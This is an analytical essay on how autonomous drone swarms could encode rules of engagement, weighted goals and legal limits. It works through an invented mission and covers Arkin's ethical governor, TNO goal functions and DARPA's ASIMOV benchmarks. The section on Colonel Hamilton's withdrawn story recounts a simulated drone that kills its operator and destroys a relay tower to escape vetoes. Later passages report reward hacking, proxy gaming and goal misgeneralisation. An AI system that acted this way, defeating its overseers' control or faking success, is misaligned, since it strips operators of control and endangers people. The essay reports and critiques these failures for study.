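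A swarm can wait more safely than the Patriot crew, who thought a missile was about to hit them and that waiting would probably kill them. A drone attacking a truck is rarely in that position, and it has no crew to lose. A planner who copies a self-defence rule from a crewed system into a drone also copies a readiness to fire on doubtful evidence, which made sense only because people were in danger.

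### Rules that a ship's crew can change

The US Navy's Aegis combat system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, also has an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle one target at a time. Work groups Aegis with Patriot as a human-supervised system, which can select and engage targets once people activate it, while operators can still override it.

Navy crews can also shape automated reactions beforehand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for technical manuals, describes a function for entering doctrine into a combat system "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats and the tactical environments". The passage does not name Aegis. In an invented example, officers might set the system to engage anything flying towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, unless it returns a friendly signal.

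A rule like that is a target profile, and it would repeat one of the Patriot's weaknesses if it treated a missing signal as evidence of an enemy. Its advantage is that officers can write it for the waters around them and cancel it when a friendly squadron is due to return. People preparing a swarm can also write a narrow profile for one valley on one night, but they can't cancel it after contact is lost. The nearest substitute is an expiry time, after which the profile matches nothing and the drone takes its default action.

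## Encoding by rules, by weighted goals, and by both

Different people write the target list, the no-strike list, the collateral limit and the engagement criteria, but a drone needs one program that combines them. The program's designer has to decide what happens when they conflict, such as when the highest-ranked target is beside a house. Some designers write everything as rules that permit, require or forbid an attack. Others give each goal a weight and have the software choose the option with the best total score. Mixed designs also use weighted scores, but only to choose among options that stay within hard limits.

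### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known rule-based system. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM. His 2007 report, whose abstract appears in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), recommends building ethical constraints into a robot's behaviour from the start and suppressing any unethical action it still proposes. A component called the ethical governor suppresses these actions. By 2009 Arkin and two colleagues had built a prototype and demonstrated it in simulation.

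The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. An evidence module turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Another module retrieves the constraints in force. Each constraint is a short record with a logical formula, the law or order it comes from, a plain-language explanation and an on/off switch. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which nobody can change without "two-key permission", and short-term memory holds the mission's rules of engagement.

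Some constraints are prohibitions and others are obligations to attack. The governor permits an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise, it blocks the attack and reports the responsible constraint to the planning software and the operator.

Requiring an obligation for each attack can stop a swarm from attacking more kinds of target just because it has more drones. Suppose the orders in the invented mission oblige the drones to attack radars and launchers and don't mention trucks. No drone then attacks the truck, whether the swarm has four drones or forty. Under the weighted formula, adding a fifth drone was enough for the swarm to attack the truck.

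An attack that passes these tests goes to a collateral damage estimator. The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, discards release points that would break a prohibition, and picks the remaining one with the least expected harm. If that harm is too high for the target's military necessity, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. A table of hypothetical values sets the limit for each level of necessity. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage, which removes the cap. The governor therefore also trades civilian harm against military necessity, though in steps.

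In the first demonstration, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The team had set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it recognised. The controller proposed a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second demonstration, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The orders required attacks on convoys, and the governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would damage neither building, although anyone in the taxi might die.

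A prohibition protected the hospital regardless of the target's importance. The apartment building was safe only because the convoy was of moderate importance. If the convoy had been rated level 5, the table would have allowed the bomb to damage the building when no better release point existed.

The drone also carried Hellfire missiles. In the team's invented figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet and has a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy, while the bomb endangers them within 2,000 feet and has a 90% chance. The software never compared the two, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release point. An officer might still have chosen the bomb, but would have considered the taxi first.

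Arkin's team called accurate target recognition a major assumption of the research. Just Security notes that his 2009 book also starts from a hypothetical in which all the other necessary technologies exist. The demonstrations therefore tested whether the logic works on correct evidence. They used a single aircraft, and the governor decides only whether an attack may go ahead, so a swarm would still need an auction or a similar method to divide up the targets. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

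Without a radio link, the governor loses its outside intelligence and can't notify the operator, but it can still block attacks.

### Mission plans that software can check

The governor checks one proposed attack at a time. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), from the Naval Postgraduate School and Raytheon, applies rules to the whole mission. Its mission plan is a flow chart of goals, each with three exits. The vehicle takes the "succeed" exit when it achieves the goal, the "fail" exit when it no longer can, and the "constraint" exit when it detects that continuing would soon break an ethical constraint.

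In the invented mission, the first goal might be "attack the radar". A drone that succeeded would go on to the launcher. If the radar turned out to be inside a hospital's buffer, the constraint exit could also lead to the launcher. A drone with too little battery to reach the radar would take the fail exit to the fallback point. Brutzman and colleagues keep the constraint exit separate because it often leads to a different next goal.

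The plan also records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can recognise. Reasoning software can then prove that no vehicle breaks a constraint on any path through the plan, and check that at least one path might achieve the goals. A planner could learn before launch that a drone without a thermal camera had been given a goal whose constraint depends on one.

The proof covers only the plan. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the robot can tell when a breach is imminent, and they leave the definition of "imminent" to text and diagrams outside the model. A proof that the drone turns away when it recognises a hospital still holds if the drone mistakes the hospital for a barracks. The team developed its ideas partly through sea trials of two underwater vehicles, but these tested robot control, not decisions to use force. The team also suggests a constraint that makes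 the robot consult a commander before using lethal force, but a swarm out of contact could not meet it.

They criticise reward-based systems because software that maximises a score may favour the reward for a mission goal over ethical behaviour. Their own method relies on the planner to resolve any conflict between priorities in advance. That is manageable for four drones and three known targets. But if the swarm finds an unexpected second launcher, the plan has no branch for deciding whether it matters more than the radar.

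### Goal functions written by lawmakers and commanders

In 2019, Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO proposed weighted goals as an alternative to rules. They accept that rules are transparent and that people can generally tell when a system has broken one. But they object that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that conflicts between rules can be settled only by a trade-off between the results.

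Under one proposal, the legislature would write an "ethical goal function", a utility function that includes the laws of war and preferably applies to every kind of operation. For a particular mission, the government and the military authorities would add strategic goals and the rules of engagement. The commander would then write a mission goal function within those bounds and give each goal a weight. The software would predict the results of each course of action and pick the one with the highest score, but it must never change the function. If no ethical goal function exists when a mission begins, the commander may write that part too, and the legislature can evaluate it.

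Elands and colleagues present this as a framework for meaningful human control, a phrase from the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons. They argue that current operations barely achieve such control, because so many people and programs contribute that hardly anyone can understand how an outcome came about. With goal functions, the legislature would make the ethical choices in advance, and a court could trace an unlawful result to whoever was responsible. They also expect less moral pressure on commanders and fewer "over-cautious decisions". The second benefit is doubtful, because a cautious commander may ask for another look at the target.

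Their version of control also includes supervision during the mission. The system explains its planned course of action, and the commander can approve or veto it before execution and abort the mission later. Anyone who overrides the system is answerable for disregarding the limits set by the legislator or the military authorities, which gives even a commander who is in contact with the swarm a reason not to intervene. If the swarm loses contact, the commander can no longer veto or abort. The commander can still ask the system beforehand what it would do in hypothetical scenarios, but only in scenarios that somebody thinks of.

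If the legislature sets the penalty per expected death and the commander sets the target values, nothing puts them on a common scale, so the commander can cancel most of the penalty's effect by multiplying every target value by ten. To prevent this, the legislature would have to cap the value of a launcher or state how many expected deaths destroying one can justify, and few parliaments would want to vote on that figure.

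How a swarm combines uncertain outcomes matters as much as the weights. Elands and colleagues mention averaging them or judging each course of action by its worst case. Suppose a shot at the launcher has a one-in-ten chance of killing five people, at 4 points per death. Its average score is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, so a drone using averages attacks. Its worst case is a miss that kills all five, which scores −20. Even a shot that endangers nobody can miss, which scores zero, the same as doing nothing, so a swarm that judged by worst cases would have no reason to attack anything. Elands and colleagues do not assign this choice to the legislature or the commander, so it would probably fall to an engineer.

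TNO's later work is more cautious about goal functions. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, say that a set of rules may be enough for relatively predictable systems in limited settings, such as the Goalkeeper gun that defends Dutch warships. For complex, urgent situations they propose a mathematical "harm model" fixed in advance, with the human "before the loop", but they describe this approach as "still heavily under research".

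Their fictional example is a United Nations compound under attack by small armed drones while refugees walk towards it. The commander avoids shooting down drones above the refugees, but then she loses the video showing where the refugees are. If she keeps firing, she may kill some of them, but if she stops, the drones will hit the compound they are about to reach. She switches the defences to automatic, although in that mode they are less accurate than a skilled operator.

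The example fairly challenges Arkin's design, which holds fire whenever its rules don't require an attack, because here people also die when the system holds fire. The challenge applies less to a swarm sent to hunt a radar, because waiting usually endangers nobody. Even in this example, the operator is the backup and must take over if the objective function and the software's model of the world don't cover the situation.

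### Hard limits around a weighted score

Elands, Huizing and colleagues also called it "an interesting option" to hard-code some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as a "red line" around the goal function. They expected this to give lower scores in theory but to make the system easier to trust and understand. Kwik and colleagues' design for computing proportionality has the same structure, since it discards illegal decisions and then ranks the rest.

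In the invented mission, closing off the launcher before the auction reduces the expected value the plan removes from 13.44 points to 10.56. If a governor blocks the launcher only after the auction, the two drones sent there have nothing to attack, and the plan removes 8.4 points unless they can bid again. A swarm with hard limits therefore works better if it applies them both before the auction and just before each attack.

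Hard limits also fit the principle that lower commanders may tighten the rules of engagement but not loosen them. If the prohibitions from every level of command all apply, adding one can only reduce the number of permitted attacks. Under Arkin's scheme, however, an attack also needs at least one obligation, so a battalion that adds "enemy trucks must be engaged" permits attacks that were previously blocked. The software should therefore accept new prohibitions from lower commanders but reject new obligations.

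Weights can't be checked this way. When a lower commander raises the launcher's value, the effect on the house depends on the penalty per death and on what the other drones are doing. With hard limits, the commander could change the values freely and the drones would still attack only what higher headquarters had permitted. This suggests putting conditions that a commander's values must never outweigh among the limits, and preferences between permitted attacks in the score.

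### Who writes each part

The three designs assign the same work to different places:

| What someone must write | Ethical governor | Naval Postgraduate School plans | TNO goal functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits from the law of war | Prohibitions in long-term memory | Constraints in the mission plan | The legislature's ethical goal function |
| The commander's priorities | Obligations and a necessity level from 1 to 5 | The order of goals | Weights in the mission goal function |
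| What each term means to a sensor | The evidence module | Text and diagrams outside the plan | The system's model of the world |

Engineers do most of the work of linking a rule's terms to sensor data. Arkin's constraint on cultural sites forbids an attack when the target is "in proximity" to one but gives no distance, so someone has to set a distance in the software that checks for proximity. A limit of 50 metres might let the governor permit an attack beside a cemetery wall, while a limit of 500 metres would make it forbid one several streets away. A lawyer could approve the constraint without seeing that limit.

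TNO wanted to stop manufacturers' programmers from setting a weapon's objectives. With goal functions, programmers no longer set the main weights, but the manufacturer may still supply the hit probabilities and harm estimates that those weights multiply. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues warn against a developer deciding how a moral value should affect a system's behaviour. By then, TNO listed the ethical goal function as one method among many, alongside selecting training data and fencing off the machine's workplace.

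They also identify a neglected period between development and operation, when people tailor a system to a particular mission, and say that methods for it are lacking. For a swarm, this is when someone enters the values, buffers and expiry times. That person may be a staff officer, as with the Army's artillery software, yet none of the three designs gives staff officers a formal role. If the commander signs a list that says "radar, launcher, truck" and a captain turns it into 10, 6 and 2, the captain has decided that the swarm will leave the truck alone.

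The 2023 TNO paper proposes a team with a mandate to decide, including lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and non-governmental organisations. But Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should. Heijnen and colleagues say that designers rarely involve citizens of the mission area. In the invented mission, those citizens would include the family in the house beside the launcher.

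Publishing the ethical function, as TNO proposed in 2019, would let outsiders criticise it. An enemy could also learn from it how large a penalty the software assigns to a civilian death, and so roughly how many civilians to keep near a launcher to protect it.

### Measuring whether a system follows its orders

DARPA, the US military's research agency, asks contractors in its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) for a benchmark that rates how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it. The programme builds no weapons. DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" and lists it among the things a benchmark might observe, along with the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the collateral damage estimate. It left the contractors to work out how to observe that adherence.

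DARPA's numerical targets apply to the benchmark rather than the weapons. In the first of two 12-month phases, the benchmark should be able to score 80% of test cases, and 68% of slightly varied trials should return the correct level. Both figures rise to 95% in the second phase. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems* reports that DARPA chose seven organisations. According to Space Daily, one of them, CoVar, planned to represent commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts that both people and software can read. No public result from the programme appears to include a score for commander's intent.

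The University of New South Wales announced that it held an ASIMOV contract with Arizona State University (UNSW, 2025). Later that year, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) published *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, on how software could set ethical weights itself. They acknowledge US Defense Department funding but do not name the programme.

Their example compares two scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. The software derives the weights from how much each score varies across simulations. One formula gives force protection a weight of 0.54, which ranks the first scenario higher. Another also uses an expert's prior estimates and gives force protection a weight of only 0.07, which ranks the second higher. The ranking reverses when force protection's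 weight falls below 0.46.

Neither formula clearly measures importance. The one that uses the expert's estimates gives the most weight to the score that departs furthest from them. The expert's guess about proportionality was further off than the guess about force protection, so proportionality counts about thirteen times as much. The other formula gives a higher weight to a score that varies by similar amounts in both scenarios, although Akay and colleagues argue that such a score should count for less. They use synthetic data and assume that someone has already found a way to measure proportionality. They intend the method mainly for testing, with a commander making the final choice, but say an autonomous system could use it when deciding whether to fire.

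Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, tested a control program in simulation. They also credit DARPA without naming ASIMOV, though their benchmark shares its principles and much of its vocabulary. Their simulated quadcopter searched an area for targets such as a mobile radar, given approximate locations and an order of priority. They ran the program through 215 configurations. It recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it should have held back. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

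They report that it failed this test even at low ethical difficulty, but their scale weakens that finding. A scene's difficulty for a given test is the rating of its easiest factor, so a scene can rate low when only one factor is easy. In their example table, the thickest fog rates 100 and midday sun rates 10, so a flight through the thickest fog at noon rates 10.

Failing a test can also raise a system's score. In one of their examples, a system passes tests rated 30, 80 and 50 and receives the lowest rating, 30, as its score, with 100% confidence. On the next run it fails the test rated 30. The software leaves that test out, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 66%. A buyer who looked only at the score would think the system had improved.

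The part of the study closest to commander's intent compares two runs that differed only in the order of priorities. The quadcopter searched and approached differently in each. Diller and colleagues call this a qualitative result, and it shows that changing the priorities changes the drone's behavior. To find out whether the drone did what a commander intended, they would also have to show the same scenes to the officer who set the priorities and ask what it should have done.

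## When the function departs from what the commander meant

A swarm can apply its scoring function correctly and still make attacks its commander would have refused. The fault is then in the function, and it can take four forms.

The staff may leave a goal out. In the invented mission, suppose the commander wants one drone held back in case a second launcher appears. The function gives an unused drone no value, so the software sends the fourth one at the launcher for a gain of 1.44. Subtracting 1.5 for each drone used would have kept it in reserve and still released it for a new launcher, where it would gain 3.6 − 1.5 = 2.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a drone that earns points for coverage hovers near users while dangerously draining its battery.

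The function may include the goal but give it the wrong weight. If a captain hears the commander call the radar "vital" and enters a weight of 16 instead of 10, the launcher's second drone goes to the radar, which the commander may not have wanted.

The function may score a proxy, something the sensors can measure that usually goes along with the goal. Suppose the drones count the radar as destroyed once it stops transmitting. If its crew switch it off when they hear the first drone, the software records a success, and the next round of bidding reassigns the second drone from the radar to the truck. The crew can switch the radar back on when the aircraft arrive. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that targeting software may learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

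A function that was right at launch can also become wrong during the mission. If friendly infantry capture the launcher an hour later and start towing it away, the function still assigns it 6 points, and the swarm attacks its own side. An outdated no-strike list fails in the same way.

Adjusting the weights fixes the function only when the weights were wrong. If the function omits one of the commander's goals, it needs a new term, and if it uses a proxy for a goal, it needs a better measurement. To handle events that occur after the function is written, the planner can only add expiry times and conditions that the drones can check in flight.

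### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that attacked its own operator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces his account, in which a simulated drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each attack. The operator sometimes refused, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After the trainers taught it that it would "lose points" for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

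Hamilton soon withdrew the story. He told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had not conducted any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original version and no details of where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible.

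The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone, but anyone can check its logic with arithmetic. Suppose a drone with plenty of missiles faces five sites and gains an average of 6 points from attacking each, but its operator refuses two of them. Killing the operator would then gain the drone 12 points. A penalty of 10 points would not prevent this, and a penalty of 20 would fail once the operator refused four sites, which are worth 24 points. The War Zone asked why the drone only lost points for attacking friendly forces when programmers could have blocked such attacks. That hard constraint would have protected the operator no matter how many sites they refused.

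But that constraint would not have protected the tower, which nobody had listed. The programmers would have needed to forbid any attack until the operator had approved that particular target. Destroying the tower would then have gained nothing, because the drone still could not attack without approval. In Hamilton's version, the drone must have been free to attack unless the operator said no. A swarm sent to work without a link has to have the same freedom, so only the limits loaded beforehand can restrain it.

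Hamilton's story has little relevance to a swarm that runs an auction over a fixed list of targets. The software in the invented mission scores attacks on a radar, a launcher and a truck, and has no option to attack its operator. For the story to happen, Hamilton's drone would have to be able to fire at anything without the approval it supposedly needed, and its training would have to include simulated missions in which killing the operator raised the score.

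### Asking commanders for numbers

A wrong weight often comes from the question the commander was asked. The quickest method is direct rating, such as asking how important it is, out of 100, to destroy targets and to spare civilians. Decision analysts usually score each goal from its worst to its best result in the case at hand, so a goal's weight should rise when those results are further apart. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that direct ratings did not change with this range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people adjusted their weights too little under both methods it tested.

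Suppose the commander rates the two goals equally, and the launcher stands beside the house. Depending on how the four drones are used, the expected value destroyed ranges from 0 to 13.44, and expected deaths range from 0 to 2.0, the figure if all four attack the launcher. Equal weights make 2.0 deaths count the same as 13.44 points, or 6.72 points per death, and the swarm leaves the launcher alone. Then a second truck, also worth 2, parks under an apartment block, where each shot carries 5 expected deaths. The worst plan would now cause 20 expected deaths, so under the same equal weights a death counts for only 0.67 points. The swarm still doesn't attack the second truck, but because the truck is there, it now attacks the launcher and endangers the family in the house.

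Army officers and engineers both make mistakes when they set weights. Captain Jonathan Schropfer writes in *Army Chemical Review* that improper weighting is a common mistake when staffs compare courses of action. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who don't know the theory set weights by importance alone. Parnell and Trainor use swing weights, which also account for the range of possible results. The commander imagines every goal at its worst result, chooses which one to raise to its best first, and then compares the other improvements with that one. The answers hold only for those ranges, so the commander would have to answer again once the second truck arrived.

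A trade-off question asks how much of one thing would make up for another, and a planner can keep that rate fixed when the range changes. However, *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* reports that people tend to give more weight to whichever of the two things they state their answer in. Asked how many destroyed trucks would make up for one expected death, a commander might answer two, which is 4 points per death. Asked how many expected deaths would be acceptable for destroying two trucks, the same commander might answer one-half, which is 8 points per death. The swarm attacks the launcher beside the house at 4 points but not at 8, and a staff that asks only one of these questions won't discover the inconsistency.

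A captain who answers on the commander's behalf adds another source of error. A staff could check for it by comparing the captain's weights with the commander's. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* describes a similar check, in which researchers compared the weights that 200 subjects gave to criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site with weights from managers at the US Department of Energy.

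Commanders may find it easier to compare two plans than to assign a number to each target. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) describes software that repeatedly queries a decision maker and updates its estimate of the weights after each answer. A query might show one plan with two drones on the launcher and another with one drone on the launcher and one on the truck. If the launcher is worth 6, a commander who prefers the first plan values the truck at less than 2.4. The method assumes that a plan's separate scores can be added together and that the decision maker weighs them the same way every time. The second assumption fails for a commander who would spare the truck on a quiet day but attack it on the eve of an offensive.

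Software can also infer weights from a commander's past choices, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. It requires assuming a model of how preferences lead to choices, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the choices still leave the preferences ambiguous. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that this ambiguity remains even with infinite data.

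Suppose a commander has always sent two drones to the radar and two to the launcher. If the launcher is worth 6 and the truck 2, any radar value between 5 and 15 is consistent with that record. But a fifth drone would go to the truck if the radar is worth less than 12.5 and to the radar if it is worth more. Another thousand missions with four drones would not show whether the radar is worth more or less than 12.5.

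The usual methods also assume that the person chose nearly as well as possible. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues call this a big limitation when the person is still learning (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026). An officer new to drones might send too many at every radar, and the software would record the mistake as a preference. An officer may also have spared trucks only because the rules of engagement protected them, and the software could wrongly infer that the officer didn't care about hitting them.

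### Testing the function before launch

Whatever the source of the weights, a staff can judge them by the attacks they produce. It can run the allocation software on thousands of simulated missions, varying the number of drones, the chances of a kill and the positions of civilians, and list every different set of attacks that results. Ideally the commander would decide how to use the drones in a sample of these missions before seeing the software's allocation.

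The staff can then change one setting at a time and record where the plan switches. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009), a design for matching weapons to threats, likewise suggests leaving weights adjustable so that people can see their effect in offline scenarios. In the invented mission, without the house, the results would include these:

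| Setting | Value entered | Plan switches at | What the swarm then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's value | 2 | 2.4 | Moves the launcher's second drone to the truck |
| Launcher's value | 6 | 5 | Moves the launcher's second drone to the truck |
| Radar's value | 10 | 15 | Moves the launcher's second drone to the radar |
| Chance of destroying the truck | 0.6 | 0.72 | Moves the launcher's second drone to the truck |
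| Cost per drone | 0 | 1.44 | Leaves the fourth drone unused |

If a commander is unsure whether a launcher is worth three trucks or two and a half, the second row shows that the answer decides whether the swarm attacks the truck. The table can still mislead, because it changes one setting at a time. Either the truck's value or the chance of destroying it can rise by almost 20% on its own without changing the plan. If both rise by 10%, attacking the truck gains 2.2 × 0.66 = 1.452, which is more than 1.44, so the swarm attacks it. The staff therefore also has to vary settings together.

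Finding rare bad attacks takes many simulated missions. If the function selects a particular bad attack in one mission in a thousand, a test of 1,000 missions has a 37% chance of missing it. Running about 3,000 missions reduces that chance to 5%.

Simulation is good at exposing wrong weights in the utility function, but it exposes a missing goal only if the commander examines the plans and notices, for instance, that no drone is ever in reserve. If the function treats a radar that has switched itself off as destroyed, a simulator that does the same will not reveal the error. Programmers who share the planner's assumptions could easily build such a simulator.

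### Policies trained by reward

A planner can calculate those switching values because people wrote the scoring function. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a neural network tries actions in simulation, receives a reward after good results, and adjusts itself so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. The trained network, called a policy, then chooses the drone's actions in flight without having to calculate the reward.

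*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) uses a table of values to train a policy that chooses which incoming drone each defensive weapon should engage. The reward is zero if nothing gets through. Otherwise, it is minus the explosive power of each drone that hits, multiplied by the value of the zone it hits. The policy's inputs describe the drones and the weapons but not the values of the zones, so if a commander decided after training that a power station mattered more than a depot, the policy could not account for the change without retraining. By contrast, raising the launcher from 6 to 9 in the written function takes effect in the next auction.

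A reward that looks sensible can also train the wrong behaviour. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained simulated fighter aircraft to escape from opponents. Their basic reward only deducted points, 2 for being shot down or shooting a teammate and 5 for leaving the area. They then added 0.1 points for every time step in which an aircraft was more than 13 kilometres from opponents and flying faster than 600 knots. With this bonus, the aircraft left the area more often and suffered more defeats. Twenty such steps were enough to offset the penalty for being shot down, and an episode could last 300 steps. One of the two aircraft types had a top speed of exactly 600 knots, so under the rule as written it could never earn the bonus.

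The reward total would have hidden this problem, because the aircraft could be shot down and still finish with a positive score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to record real results separately from the reward. Selmonaj and colleagues did this by measuring survival time and counting losses across 1,000 test episodes.

They also tested a heavier penalty for friendly fire, which took 2 points from the victim as well as from the aircraft that fired. Friendly fire fell, but more fights ended in draws. They kept the lighter penalty because accepting the risk improved combat performance. That was reasonable for a simulation meant to explore tactics. In a real weapon, the same choice would set how many friendly deaths a commander accepts in exchange for more victories, and an engineer could make that choice while tuning the software.

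*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of trained software that surprised its makers. It distinguishes software that satisfies only the literal terms of its reward from software that breaks limits its designers thought were fixed. In one account, software playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success. A drone whose reward depended on its own sensors reporting a kill could learn to fake success in a similar way.

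Some learned behaviour isn't mentioned in the reward. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) describes simulated aircraft that earn points for kills, for winning and for pointing at a nearby enemy. Several aircraft learn to attack one target together, although the reward has no term for this. The paper credits the network's design and an extra training task on target priorities, so training did encourage the behaviour somewhat. Still, a commander couldn't tell from the reward how many drones should attack the radar, whereas in the written function the marginal gains determine the number.

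Even with a correct reward, a system can learn the wrong goal. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes software trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When testers moved the coin, the software ignored it and still went to the right. The same could happen to a swarm trained in a simulation where launchers always stood at the end of a track. A policy that attacked whatever stood there would pass every test in that simulation. The paper adds that making such a system more capable can make the results worse. It mainly concerns large language models, but the coin example involved a much simpler agent.

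When a trained drone attacks the wrong thing, investigators may struggle to find out why. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, a West Point commentary on autonomous weapons, argues that the layers of a neural network hide the path from reward to output. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows that the cause can be misread even in a tiny teaching example, where software should avoid pits. It calculates that ending in a pit becomes the best policy once the reward for doing so exceeds 7.774. With a reward of 20, the software went for the pit in all ten training runs, which was the best policy for that reward. With a reward of 5, it also went for the pit, but only because it had not trained enough to find something better. *Q-Learning Lab* reports that this second case was at first mistaken for a fault in the reward.

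They could tell the two apart because the example was small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, which nobody can do for a swarm over a real valley. An investigator would have to train the policy for longer and see whether it still attacked the truck. Even if it did, more training might change that.

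## What the law counts as an attack, and whose decision it is

The law of war binds people and states, so a lawyer examining a swarm's strike has to work out who decided on it and when. The answer depends on what counts as an attack. Protocol I, which also contains the proportionality rule, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A drone diving on a radar clearly qualifies, but the definition leaves open whether four strikes by one swarm over six hours are one attack or four.

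Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and to refrain from launching an attack whose expected harm would be excessive. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

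The phrase "plan or decide upon" covers more people than the commander. In the invented mission, the captain who turns the priority order "radar, launcher, truck" into the values 10, 6 and 2 is planning the attacks, and whoever sets the buffer around the hospital arguably is too. The phrase fits an engineer who chose a default setting years earlier, with no particular operation in mind, much less well.

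### One attack or several

Suppose the invented mission lasts six hours. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander's decision to launch it covers every strike. If each strike is a separate attack that begins when a drone picks its target, the commander has only decided to send the drones. In that case, nobody decides on a strike in the sixth hour or can perform the duties in Article 57.

The choice also changes how much civilian harm the law allows. Suppose two drones attack the radar, one attacks the launcher and one attacks the truck. The house now stands beside the truck, so the shot at the truck carries 0.5 expected deaths. Together the drones remove 13.2 points of expected value, of which the truck accounts for 1.2. If the mission is one attack, the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.5 / 13.2, or about 0.04. If the truck strike is a separate attack, the ratio is 0.5 / 1.2, or about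 0.42. With a threshold of 0.25, the truck strike is allowed only as part of the mission. If missions are judged as single attacks, a planner could make a poorly justified strike lawful by sending other drones at something valuable on the same flight.

The campaign group Article 36 (2016) warned that existing law doesn't prevent states from construing "an attack" more and more broadly, and feared they would do so until human legal judgement became meaningless. If six hours can count as one attack, it is hard to say why six days could not. The group's proposed remedy included timely human judgement and "a potential for timely intervention", but no one can intervene while a swarm is out of contact.

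Counting every explosion as a separate attack would be absurd. An officer who orders forty shells onto one gun position makes one decision about one place at one time, so it is natural to call the barrage one attack. That description fits less well as the strikes spread over hours and the officer no longer knows where they will land.

A broad reading also burdens the attacker, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack then lasts as long as the mission. A commander who learns in the second hour that the launcher has parked beside a hospital ought to suspend the attack but cannot. Commanders cannot recall an artillery shell either, but its flight is too short for them to learn much. The commander of a swarm can only prepare for this duty before launch, by loading conditions that stop an attack, such as an expiry time or a no-strike check before each dive.

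### The Red Cross's reading

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as an attack and when it begins. The ICRC's position is that an autonomous weapon carries out an attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, and that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon. On this view, two drones that hit the radar together carry out one attack. A strike on the truck is a separate attack with its own proportionality test, but both attacks begin at launch.

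| | The mission is one attack | Each strike is an attack that begins when the drone picks its target | Each strike is an attack that begins at launch (ICRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks if the swarm strikes the radar, launcher and truck | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| When people can assess the attack | Before launch | Never, without a link | Before launch, for every possible strike |
| Advantage that counts against harm to the family in the house | The whole mission's | The truck's | The truck's |

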